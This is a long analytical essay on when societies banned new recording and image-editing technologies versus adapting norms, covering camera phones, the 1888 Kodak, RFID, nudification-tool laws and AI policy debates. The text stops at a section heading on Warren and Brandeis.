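# When societies adapted their norms to new recording and editing technologies, and when they banned them

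## What counts as a ban, what counts as adaptation, and how to judge them

New ways of recording people or altering their image have threatened people's privacy and reputations since the first hand-held cameras went on sale in the 1880s. Hidden microphones, photo-editing software, phone cameras and camera glasses followed, and generative AI (software that produces new images, sound, video or text on request) now lets people fabricate a stranger's voice or naked body. Governments have banned some of these tools outright. Others have stayed on sale while people changed their manners, professions wrote codes of conduct, viewers grew warier and legislators passed narrow laws against particular abuses. Knowing which response served people better, and in what circumstances, would help policymakers decide how to handle AI, but the question is hard to settle, partly because "ban" and "adaptation"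 each cover several different arrangements. The history of the camera phone includes examples of all of them.

### The terms, as they apply to the camera phone

A *capability* is something a technology newly lets people do. The camera phone let people photograph strangers unnoticed, because someone taking a picture with a phone looks much like someone reading a message on it.

A *capability ban* is a rule against making, selling or having the tool itself. Saudi Arabia had one in 2004, when it prohibited the sale of phones with cameras. According to The Register's *Saudi ministers urge removal of camera phone ban* (2004), leisure centres in many other countries kept such phones off their premises, but only Saudi Arabia had made them illegal.

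The leisure centres had adopted a *place rule*, which forbids the tool only in certain places. Changing rooms are the usual example. The Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Use of Cameras and Other Recording Devices in Locker Rooms* summarises a 2008 state law that requires anyone who owns or runs a locker room to adopt a written policy on which recording devices people may use there and when. The policy must also bar everyone from photographing a nude or partly nude person with a cell phone.

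A *use rule* leaves a tool legal and forbids one harmful use of it. In 2019 the British Parliament passed such a rule for England and Wales, adding section 67A to the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* to prohibit photographing under people's clothing. A person commits the offence by recording an image, beneath someone's clothing, of genitals, buttocks or underwear that would not otherwise be visible. The person must act without the victim's consent or a reasonable belief in it, and must intend that somebody will look at the image for sexual gratification or to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Because prosecutors have to prove all of these elements, the section does not apply to the phone's maker, the shop that sold it or a tourist whose snapshot catches a stranger by accident.

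Most photographs of strangers fall under no such law, so people rely on manners instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions and pressure keep in place. *Norm adaptation* is a change in shared expectations, etiquette, professional codes or viewers' habits while the capability stays available. The clearest example is asking before taking a picture. The Pew Research Center's *Almost half of Americans say people have gotten ruder* reports that 74% of 9,609 American adults surveyed in November 2024 said photographing or filming someone without permission is rarely or never acceptable. Of the eight public behaviours in the survey, only smoking around other people drew wider disapproval, at 77%.

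Last, a *built-in signal* is a feature that shows others the tool is or was in use. A South Korean regulation requires phone cameras to make a shutter sound, so that people nearby can hear a picture being taken and object. People can get around it by installing silent-camera apps or ordering phones from abroad, so some of its defenders want rules for those too, as The Asia Business Daily's *Phone with 'Chalkak' Sound to Prevent Hidden Cameras* reported in 2023.

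### Why pure cases are rare

Almost no society has used only one of these arrangements. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that four constraints together regulate behaviour: law, norms, markets and what he called architecture, meaning the physical world or software as people have built it. These constraints can reinforce one another or compete. The Korean shutter sound involves all four. A regulation requires a noise in the phone's design, the noise helps bystanders enforce a norm, and developers sell apps that remove it.

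Saudi Arabia's capability ban on camera phones also gave way to a mixture of place rules and use rules. When the government lifted the sales ban in January 2005, it let schools, universities and businesses decide whether to admit the phones, according to *Camera Phones Legal but Individual Restrictions Apply* (Maha Akeel, 2005). King Abdul Aziz University in Jeddah continued to keep them out. The religious police, who said they opposed only misuse, confiscated phones or defaced the lenses when someone complained. Wisconsin's legislature combined place rules and use rules from the start. The Act that required locker-room policies also set penalties of up to 90 days in jail for capturing a nude image in a locker room and up to nine months for distributing it.

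Britain's newest legislation is harder to classify. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "generator of purported intimate images", which covers nudification tools (software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image). This is a capability ban, although it does not cover possession. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool on a person without consent. The maker of a general image generator with serious safeguards therefore has a defence that a dealer in undressing apps does not, so the ban works partly like a use rule. Schedule 13 of the same Act, which was not yet in force in July 2026, contains a use rule against taking intimate photographs without consent, with exemptions for things like medical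 care and ordinary family pictures of children. It also makes it an offence to install or adapt equipment with the intention of taking such photographs, but the equipment stays legal for everyone else.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws the line differently. It separates "capability-modifying" measures, which affect what AI systems exist and who can get them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Adaptation in this sense can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop the attempt from succeeding, or repair the damage afterwards. It includes criminal penalties for misuse, so Section 67A would count as adaptation, whereas norm adaptation is narrower and excludes penalties. The paper also points out that adaptation rarely happens by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain, for example, fell partly because of speed limits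 and road-safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians grew more careful. Law may therefore contribute a good deal to the success of adaptation, and manners to the success of a ban, so the useful question is usually which mixture worked.

### Four yardsticks

To say that a mixture worked, one needs a measure of success, and four are in common use.

The most obvious criterion is harm to the people whom others record or depict, but this is hard to count. Opponents of ending the Korean shutter sound said the authorities detect more than 5,000 cases of illegal filming a year, but that figure depends on how hard the police look as well as on how many people film illegally. It also leaves out victims who never learn that a picture exists.

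Judging a rule means weighing the harm it avoids against the legitimate uses it prevents. During the Saudi ban, the newspaper editor Abdul Rahman Al-Rashid argued that most people, including engineers, doctors and home buyers, used phone cameras for good purposes, and that education should deal with the few who did not (Arab News, *Banned Camera Phones Selling Like Hot Cakes in Jeddah's Black Market*). Bernardi and colleagues call this general problem a "use-misuse tradeoff". An AI company that removes knowledge about viruses from its system may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and people who fight disease. A rule prevents fewer legitimate uses when it separates them cleanly from the harmful one, as Section 67A does, which restricts honest photographers very little.

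People tend to overlook who bears the burden of a ban or an adaptation. A society can appear to have adapted when only the likely victims have changed their behaviour, by keeping off beaches, taking down their pictures or staying out of public life. Bans also burden particular people. Under the Saudi place rules, guards at a girls' college in Taif searched students' bags and confiscated phones of every kind, and one student complained that she could no longer ring home for a lift. At the university in Jeddah, students objected that teachers brought in camera phones regardless. Official reckonings seldom include such burdens. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) gave a reason when discussing health hazards, which is that the costs of preventive action are tangible, quick to appear and easy to assign, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer, slower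 and more scattered.

The last criterion is how long the ban or adaptation lasted. By November 2004, four Saudi ministries had called camera phones a "fait accompli" and asked for an end to the sales ban. Dawn's *Fahd urged to lift ban on camera cell phones* reported that smuggling from neighbouring countries had increased, shops were selling the phones illegally, and the ministries expected special camera-free models for the Saudi market to cost much more. Two months later the government had to abandon the ban. The drafters of section 67A wanted a more durable rule and set no limit on what counts as "equipment", which the Crown Prosecution Service expects will keep the offence usable as devices change. Seven years on, Parliament has voted to widen the rule rather than abandon it, by absorbing the part on recording images into the broader offence in Schedule 13.

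The yardsticks can conflict. A strict place rule may spare many people an unwanted photograph but put the whole burden on young women. No formula converts one effect into the other, so saying that a measure "worked" means little unless the author names the yardstick.

### The missing counterfactual and the two errors

Even with a standard for judging decisions about these technologies, we almost never know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened under a different decision. A country that bans a device never finds out whether good manners would have been enough to control its use, and one that waits cannot tell how many victims a ban would have spared.

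A society can therefore make two errors. It can ban a tool that people would have learned to live with, and needlessly lose its benefits, or it can wait for habits to form while more people are harmed. Safety regulators call these errors false positives and false negatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem for AI in general as an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm.

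To find out how common the first error is, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases from health and environmental policy that someone had described as needless regulation. They reported the results in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed with high confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both tests: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. In about a third of the 88 the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between".

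That conclusion does not carry over easily to cameras and image software. A chemical either causes cancer at a given dose or it does not, so later research can show that an alarm was false. Nobody doubted that some people would misuse camera phones, and no laboratory result could have disproved it. Banning them was a mistake only if milder measures would have contained the misuse with fewer drawbacks, which is a counterfactual claim. If calling a ban an error required proof that there was no risk, hardly any ban on a recording device would count as one. Their work also illustrates a general problem, that the choice of cases strongly affects the lesson, because a handful of books had supplied most of the 88 cases and the writers of those books had often not made their criteria clear.

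Nobody can observe how the same society would have fared both with and without a ban, so a practical approach is to look for features that predict whether an unnecessary ban or a failure to ban is the more likely error. Possible predictors are visibility, repeat contact, whether the harm can be reversed, whether the harmful use can be separated from other uses, shared benefit, and the presence of a chokepoint, which is a small set of suppliers, hosts or users through which authorities can enforce a rule.

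### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of study bear on these questions, and each leaves something out.

- A case history can show the order of events and the routes by which people got round a rule, but it cannot show what would have happened without the rule.
- A comparison between places can show that a different outcome was possible under a different rule, but it cannot by itself separate the rule from everything else that differs between the places.
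- A survey can show what people approve of or fear at a given date, but it cannot show what they do.
- An experiment, in which researchers assign people to conditions at random, can show that a particular change caused a difference in their responses, but it cannot show how habits develop over years among people who keep meeting.
- An audit, in which researchers try out a tool or a safeguard themselves, can show whether it works as its maker or the law promises on the day of the test, but it cannot show how many people misuse it or suffer from it.
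- A synthetic control study can estimate what an event changed by building a stand-in for the missing counterfactual, but it cannot separate two events that happened at the same time.

Surveys need careful reading because so many claims about norms rely on them. The Pew figure of 74% comes from a panel that the centre recruited at random and weighted to match the population, so it is a good measure of opinion. The Korean government's online poll on the shutter sound found 85.6% in favour of letting users switch it off, but its 3,683 participants chose to take part, and people annoyed by the sound had the most reason to do so. A single survey also cannot show whether a norm has changed, and opinion is only part of a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm when they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they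 ought to, and these expectations often predict behaviour better than private conviction does. An American who disapproves of filming strangers may still film one at a concert if everybody else is doing it. The same entry cites research on racial prejudice in which beliefs guided conduct most in lasting relationships and least in the brief encounters typical of experiments, which is a reason to read laboratory findings about etiquette cautiously.

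Synthetic control is the least familiar of the six and comes closest to supplying the counterfactual. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) applied it in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* to nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or fabricated, made or shared without that person's consent. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a federal crime and requires platforms to remove them on notice. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for fabricated images of this kind, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers examined whether activity then fell or moved elsewhere, which is called displacement. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other forums, which they left unnamed to avoid sending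 them visitors.

For each section of a forum that hosted fabricated images, they built a comparison out of the same forum's other pornographic sections, the "donors". If Y(t) is the number of posts in the section under study in week t, and D₁(t) to Dₙ(t) are the numbers in the donor sections, the method chooses weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, so that the weighted sum follows Y(t) as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in any later week is the gap:

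gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁D₁(t) + w₂D₂(t) + … + wₙDₙ(t)]

To judge whether a gap might be due to chance, they repeated the procedure for every donor section as though the event had happened there, then ranked the sections by how much the average squared gap grew after the event. On the forum they call Website A, the deepfake section averaged 737 more posts a week than its comparison and ranked first of 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The request board on 4chan gained about 3,300 posts a week and also ranked first, but of only ten sections, so a result like this would arise by chance one time in ten. A section for AI-generated images on Website B gained 103 posts a week.

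These numbers are good evidence against a general collapse in activity but weaker evidence about the law. The vote and the shutdown fell a week apart, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat them as one event because they cannot separate their effects. On Website A the gap began to open in mid-March, before either event, around the time of a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. An outage had also taken 4chan offline for eleven days just before the House vote. On Website B users choose their own tags, so some of the change may be in how they label posts. The method also assumes that the event did not affect the donors, yet the Take It Down Act covers genuine intimate images as well as fabricated ones, and other sections of a pornographic forum may well contain genuine ones. Finally, the researchers saw no sign that any of the sites was taking material down, so they measured how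 people responded to an announcement and the loss of one website, not to an enforced law.

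## Theories of when norms are enough

The claim that norms would have been enough without a ban depends on a theory of how people adapt to new technology. Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed one in 2015. They argued that public fear about privacy rises and falls in much the same way with each new device, and that legislators should not base decisions on that fear while it is high.

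### The privacy panic cycle

Castro and McQuinn took their model from the "hype cycle", the research firm Gartner's name for the excitement that greets a new technology before people put it to practical use. In their "privacy panic cycle" it is alarm that overshoots. ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) lists four stages:

1. "Trusting Beginnings". Few people have the technology and few worry about it. The stage ends at the "Point of Panic", when privacy advocates raise the alarm.
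2. "Rising Panic". Journalists, policymakers and others spread the alarm until it peaks at the "Height of Hysteria".
3. "Deflating Fears". People come to understand the technology and its benefits, and worry less, until they reach the "Point of Practicality".
4. "Moving On". Most of the public no longer believes the warnings.

The historical cases are the portable camera of 1888, the transistor, and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods and read by radio. Castro and McQuinn placed drones, facial recognition and wearable devices at earlier points on the same curve. Their evidence for the camera was quotations from alarmed newspapers of the time. For RFID, it was a chart in *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) of the number of articles on RFID and privacy in each two-year period from 2000 to 2015.

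A few months later, ITIF added evidence from a Pew Research Center survey that had asked Americans whether they would accept various trades of personal information for some benefit. *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016) points out that the most acceptable trades involved familiar technologies, such as workplace cameras and shop loyalty cards, and the least acceptable involved newer ones, such as smart thermostats. In Pew's survey, 54% of respondents accepted cameras that an employer installs against theft and 24% rejected them, whereas in a 2005 survey only 15% had agreed with such monitoring and 43% had disagreed. ITIF conceded that the two surveys used different methods, so some of the change may come from the wording. In 2004, 52% of Americans worried about how much supermarkets knew about them, and in Pew's survey 32% found trading data for discounts unacceptable.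 This comparison is weaker still, because a shopper can worry about the data and still take the discount.

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had already argued more broadly that people get used to new technologies in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013). He defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially to young people's use of it. He broke such alarms down into a frightening premise, a prediction and a demand for control, and pointed out that even a true premise does not justify the control if milder measures would do. He thought people deal with valid concerns better through learning, experiment and coping than through rules written in advance. Castro and McQuinn relied on a similar mechanism. Thierer's *New ITIF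 Study on “Privacy Panics”* (Technology Liberation Front, 2015), a review of their report, quotes their view that "social norms dissuade many practices that are feasible but undesirable".

ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan. Its *Our Supporters* lists donors who gave more than $10,000 in the latest fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and several charitable foundations. The list does not cover 2015, and an argument can be right whoever funded it. But Castro and McQuinn accused privacy professionals of having a vested interest in exaggerating risk, and by the same reasoning an institute with these donors has an interest in downplaying it.

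### Which fears were right?

The main gap, which Thierer pointed out in a friendly review, is that Castro and McQuinn never said what kind of privacy harm would be serious enough to justify alarm. Without that standard, their cycle cannot be used to tell a false warning from a true one that people grew tired of hearing. The transistor fits their theory poorly, because it made tiny hidden microphones practical, and in 1968 the United States restricted devices designed for secret listening instead of getting used to them.

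A fall in the number of articles also does not show that no harm occurred. Reporters may lose interest because abuse has become routine or because the technology has disappointed people. Something like the second happened with RFID. Walmart announced that it would require tags on all its goods, but according to The MIT Press Reader's *Radio-Frequency Identification*, the tags often worked less well than the industry had hoped, and a consumer group called CASPIAN campaigned against them. RFID Journal's *Searching for Meaning in Google’s RFID Statistics* describes a decline in searches for RFID and attributes it partly to companies postponing technology projects. If people were reading less about RFID in general, a drop in articles about RFID and privacy is weak evidence that they had accepted it.

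In *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), a post for New Zealand's privacy commissioner, Tim Henwood objected that alarms help to produce the laws, designs and habits that later make a technology tolerable. A prediction of disaster that prompts someone to prevent the disaster will later look like a false alarm. The cycle's defenders and critics therefore expect the same curve, so it can't show which side is right.

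Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, had challenged the thinking behind such models before ITIF published its report. In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), she complained that people repeatedly treat privacy as an outdated value that stands in the way of progress. One writer she cites, Stewart Baker, called the right to privacy "a reactionary defense of the status quo". She traced this attitude to the idea that the self is complete and independent, and needs privacy only as a shelter from change. In her view, people develop gradually under the influence of others, and privacy gives them room to manage that influence, experiment and become critical citizens. She argued that innovation needs the same room, so privacy does not have to hold back progress.

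If Cohen is right, the fact that people got used to a technology is poor evidence that it did no damage, because people who grow up under observation may lose the standard by which they would have judged it. The objection is serious but hard to test, since almost any contentment could be read as a sign of that damage. It also applies most to her own subject, systematic surveillance by companies and governments, and less to a neighbour with a camera.

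The best reply on ITIF's side is that policymakers should wait for clear harm before they intervene. Castro makes this case in ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015), where he accepts that privacy advocates do useful work in identifying harm but opposes legislating against hypothetical harm or following polls. Premature alarm can also do harm. ITIF reports that seven in ten consumers said privacy concerns would keep them from using Google Glass, Google's camera-equipped spectacles, and that objections from privacy advocates contributed to delays in American smart meters and electronic identification. New technology may even provide privacy that people overlook. A speaker at an event held by Brookings (2017), another Washington think tank, recalled having to take pornography or condoms to a cashier, and noted that a gay teenager can now look up information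 about sexual orientation unobserved.

That reply is persuasive when the first harms are small and can be repaired, but when they are grave, waiting for clear harm means that people must be badly hurt before there is evidence to act on. An account of when norms do restrain people is still missing.

### Neighbours, strangers and contexts

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986), the best-known field study of order without law, examined how neighbours in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over things like trespassing cattle. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who used the example of a rancher and a farmer to argue that, if bargaining were free, two parties would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law held liable. Ellickson found that the residents mostly ignored their legal rights. They followed a shared rule that owners are responsible for what their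 animals do, kept rough mental accounts of favours and injuries, and used gossip or mild retaliation against anyone who would not cooperate. In the economist Bryan Caplan's summary, people fell back on common sense because learning the law and going through formal procedures was too burdensome.

Ellickson's explanation depends on a close-knit group, whose members meet often, hear about one another's behaviour and have some power to retaliate. Even in such groups, he did not claim that law was irrelevant. *Beastly Neighbors*, a law-review essay on his work, notes that he sometimes allows for "feedback loops" between law and informal order. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* adds that he does not explore where norms come from or why they tend to be efficient. His explanation is harder to apply to cameras, because a tourist who photographs a sunbather will probably never see her again, has no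 reputation with her to lose, and may be home before she learns that the picture exists.

Lawrence Lessig's four constraints (law, norms, markets and architecture) help explain why a norm that seemed sufficient can suddenly fail. His example is the sale of pornography to children. In a town, as Lessig describes it, the law forbids such sales, neighbours shun anyone who makes them, the goods cost money, and the shopkeeper can see that the customer is a child. On the internet the shopkeeper can't see the customer, so unless a programmer builds a substitute, preventing these sales depends more on the other constraints. Similarly, when making a convincing fake nude took skill and hours of labour, few people tried, and it was easy to assume that decency was the reason. An app that makes one in seconds removes that obstacle, so only decency is left to restrain people. A long period with little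 misuse is therefore weak evidence that norms were preventing it.

Unlike the panic cycle, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a test for whether a particular fear is warranted. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, held that each social setting has its own norms about which information is appropriate there and who may pass it on to whom. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explained that a doctor may share a patient's symptoms or family history with a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. Passing on information can violate privacy even when the information is not secret, which is why Nissenbaum could condemn surveillance in public places. On this view, swimmers who see one another on a beach lose no privacy, but a stranger who posts a close-up of one of them on a website violates her privacy by taking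 information out of the setting in which she disclosed it.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critical article, describes Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory is limited here because it starts from the norms that a setting already has, and a new device may change those norms. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to displace an old norm if it serves the setting's purposes better, but then people have to agree on those purposes, and they may need years of living with the device to do so.

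### Acting before the effects are known

The British scholar David Collingridge described the resulting problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built businesses and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct later, which favours trial periods and narrow rules over a permanent ban or a promise never to intervene.

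Saudi Arabia banned camera phones early, but smugglers defeated the ban. Acting early helps only if the government has some control over the supply. Much of the argument over AI is about how long such control can last.

Bernardi and colleagues think restricting who can develop an AI capability becomes less effective as costs fall. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3, completed in 2020, took at least $4.6 million worth of computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Regulators would have to monitor ever smaller developers, and eventually perhaps individuals, to keep controlling the same capability. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more effort to go into adaptation. Against AI-made election propaganda, for instance, a government can criminalise interference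 ("avoidance"), help voters check where a video came from ("defence"), and in an extreme case hold the vote again ("remedy"), as Germany has done after irregularities. They also warn that adaptation can come too late, since societies took decades to act on smoking and some harm from AI might be permanent. Leaked or fabricated nude images pose this problem because no remedy for them is equivalent to holding a vote again.

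Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that although the most advanced systems at any moment need enormous computing clusters, the cost of any fixed ability soon falls. A task that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this with a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. She therefore proposes treating the delay between an ability's first appearance and its general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming. Short delays to public releases and better forecasts can lengthen it.

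Toner adds that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once, and she limits her argument to human misuse of AI. She is concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but turning a portrait into a fake nude is the same kind of fixed ability. Her reasoning implies that a ban on the software will become less effective as copies spread, though it might still give schools, police and websites time to prepare.

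In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. They want governments to fund early-warning systems, defensive tools and incident reporting in advance. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a single leak would defeat the effort. In a follow-up for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they treat an intervention as more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They cite American policy on encryption software as a warning. The government restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, then had to retreat, and encryption went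 on to protect online banking. Britain's ban on nudification tools is fairly ordinary by their definition. It burdens toolmakers, but Parliament passed it after people had already used such tools on others.

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics doubt that societies will have time to adapt. The follow-up was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks some releases should be stopped because AI acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly and their reluctance to prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede that an attacker can misuse a new tool immediately, even though companies take years to reorganise around it, and this matters for image abuse.

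All of these proposals call for more than waiting for people to adjust, so a legislature that cites them as a reason to do nothing has misread them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a post in the newsletter AI Resilience, gives the example of cars, which were redesigned with crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags that made accidents less likely to kill. Fernando Barrio argues in *At a time when AI is fast becoming infrastructure* (2026) that resilience depends mainly on strong legal and civic institutions, and less on the strengths of individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has invested little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas restricting a few companies is quick.

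### The six conditions

Each theory identifies a condition that helps norms work or a ban hold. The six conditions below each imply a prediction that evidence could contradict.

*Visibility* means that people can tell when someone is using the tool. In Shasta County everyone could see whose cow was in the field, but people can't object to being photographed if they don't notice it. Etiquette should therefore restrain conspicuous devices better than hidden ones, and a built-in signal that users cannot disable should reduce abuse. The second prediction is wrong if secret filming is just as common where phones must make a shutter sound as in otherwise similar places without that rule.

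*Repeat contact* means that the person using the tool will have to face the person affected. Ellickson's work implies that misuse should decline faster among colleagues, classmates and neighbours than among strangers. Persistent abuse inside schools would count against at least the simple version of this prediction. The neighbours he studied could retaliate on fairly equal terms, which a girl cannot do when her whole class is passing round a fake picture of her.

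Norms develop by trial and error, so relying on them works only if people can recover from the errors. *Reversibility of harm* covers both whether someone can withdraw the image and whether the victim's reputation and peace of mind recover. The theory predicts that societies that waited for norms to develop will end up no worse off than those that legislated early if the harm is reversible, but will have victims who are still suffering after norms improve if it is not. A harm classified as irreversible may still fade, for example if viewers learn to dismiss every nude picture of a classmate as a probable fake.

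A harmful use is *separable* when legislators can describe it without also describing what honest users do, as in England's law against photographing under clothing. Where that line is clear, rules on use should outlast broad bans, though repeated prosecutions of innocent photographers under a narrow law would count against this claim. A ban on the tool itself should do little collateral damage when the tool has almost no honest use. Evidence that undressing apps have a large group of legitimate customers would weaken that claim.

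Bans should hold where a few manufacturers, hosts or licensed professionals control access to a technology, because officials can supervise ten suppliers but not ten million users. They should weaken as the number of sources grows. A ban that held for years without such a *chokepoint* would refute this theory. It can be hard to tell in advance what counts as a chokepoint. MrDeepfakes looked like one for fabricated pornography, but other forums stayed busy after it closed.

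*Shared benefit* means that the people who bear the risk also gain from the tool. Castro and McQuinn's third stage depends on it, since fears subside when people find the technology useful. Nearly everyone who owns a camera also appears in other people's photographs, and so has a reason to want both the freedom to take pictures and courtesy in taking them. Acceptance should spread quickly in such cases and stall where one group does the recording and another is exposed. Pew found that a majority accepted workplace cameras even though the employer controls the footage, which is a mild counterexample unless staff think that catching thieves benefits them too. A stronger counterexample would be a tool that its targets never use but accept as readily as its owners do, without changing where they go or what they post to avoid it.

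## Hand-held cameras, 1888 to about 1915

After the portable camera appeared in 1888, people complained that strangers could photograph them without their noticing and that companies were putting their faces on products without asking. Manners and a few local bans dealt with the first complaint, slowly and incompletely. Addressing the second took a new law in New York and a court ruling in Georgia. The portable camera is the first example in Castro and McQuinn's privacy panic cycle, but the usual lesson, that people were alarmed for a while and then got used to it, is incomplete because it leaves out these legal changes.

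### Why posing had amounted to consent

For most of the nineteenth century it was hard to photograph anyone who refused to cooperate. Sitters had to hold still for half a minute or more, usually in a studio, and the photographer needed training and chemicals. Smithsonian magazine's *The Invention of the “Snapshot” Changed the Way We Viewed the World* quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who says that people not only had to consent but "had to cooperate a lot".

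Shorter exposures meant that subjects no longer had to hold still. In 1888 George Eastman of Rochester, New York, introduced the Kodak, a small hand-held box with a fixed focus and enough film for 100 pictures. The owner pointed it, pressed a button and eventually posted the whole camera to Rochester, where Eastman's workers developed the pictures and put in new film. American Heritage's *1888 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes Eastman as writing that taking the picture was now "divorced from all the chemical manipulations" of finishing it. People with no photographic skill could now take pictures of others without their consent or even their knowledge.

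In 1889 Eastman's firm, the Eastman Dry Plate and Film Co., advertised its camera for $25, which only fairly well-off people could afford. In 1900 Eastman brought out the $1 Brownie, which he marketed to children. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* reports that by 1905 his company had sold 1.2 million cameras and nearly a third of the American population had taken up photography. The magazine's article on the snapshot reports instead that a third of households owned a camera. The household figure is more believable, but the country had about 16 million households in 1900, so even that would require several million cameras from other makers.

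The loss of the sitter's cooperation also had legal consequences. In the English case of *Pollard v. Photographic Company* (1888), a judge stopped a photographer from exhibiting and selling a portrait of a woman who had sat for him, because doing so broke an implied term of their contract. When the judge asked during argument about a picture taken "on the sly", the woman's lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to rely on.

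### The "Kodak fiend" and the beach bans

Newspapers soon called the person who took such pictures a "Kodak fiend". In December 1890, two years after the Kodak went on sale, the Hawaiian Gazette's *The Kodak Fiend* warned readers that he had caught their expressions while they chatted at the post office, and had passed the picture round for friends and enemies to laugh at. The writer advised them to "keep cool, stand erect, and wear a kindly face", so at least one journalist already expected the people in the pictures to be the ones to adapt. The writer also complained of hearing the fiend's click everywhere. The early camera therefore gave some warning, though a person who heard the click was too late to object to the picture.

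At least one seaside resort banned snapshots on its beach. In September 1891 the American Journal of Photography's *No Kodaks There* carried a report from Asbury Park, New Jersey, dated 27 July, that the town's founder, Bradley, had ordered police to arrest on sight anyone taking them. The report said that many young women had given up sea bathing for fear that their legs would end up in somebody's album, and that the ladies greeted the order with "shrieks of joy". The most repeated story about the reaction to hand-held cameras is that a resort put up a notice forbidding people to use their Kodaks on the beach, but the wording of that notice rests on later retelling. Boing Boing's *Cameraphone hysteria recapitulates portable camera hysteria of 1888* (2004) quotes it from a piece by the American broadcaster PBS, without naming the resort or the year.

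The Asbury Park report is written as comedy and mentions no actual arrests. It also suggests that Bradley was trying to placate women angry with him for making them wear stockings in the water, so this early rule about where cameras could be used may owe as much to local politics as to privacy. It was apparently not the only such rule, since the George Eastman Museum has a clipping from about 1894, *Article regarding Kodak photography being forbidden at beach*, that came from Eastman's company.

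The evidence for a ban at the Washington Monument is weaker. The PBS piece claims there was one "for a time". The closest contemporary source is the George Eastman Museum's *Newspaper article regarding S. A. Grant, Acting Secretary of War*, an 1891 clipping headed "Kodak Courtesies", about Grant giving permission to use Kodaks at the monument. Permission implies an earlier restriction, though Grant may have been lifting it for everyone or only doing someone a favour. The monument opened to the public in October 1888, a month after Eastman received his patent, so a ban that ended in 1891 could have lasted about three years at most. Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to privacy.

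Some people threatened violence. According to Smithsonian magazine, young men in Britain reportedly formed a "Vigilance Association" to thrash men who photographed women coming out of the sea, and an American writer described women on a train trying to smash a voyeur's Kodak. *Rethinking Propriety in the Age of Instantaneous Photography* (2020), a study of E. W. Hornung's novel *The Camera Fiend*, lists among its sources a Dundee newspaper article from August 1900 headlined "Camera Fiend: Committee of Physical Violence". These accounts show that some people thought such photographers deserved a beating, but not how often anyone was beaten.

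### Warren and Brandeis

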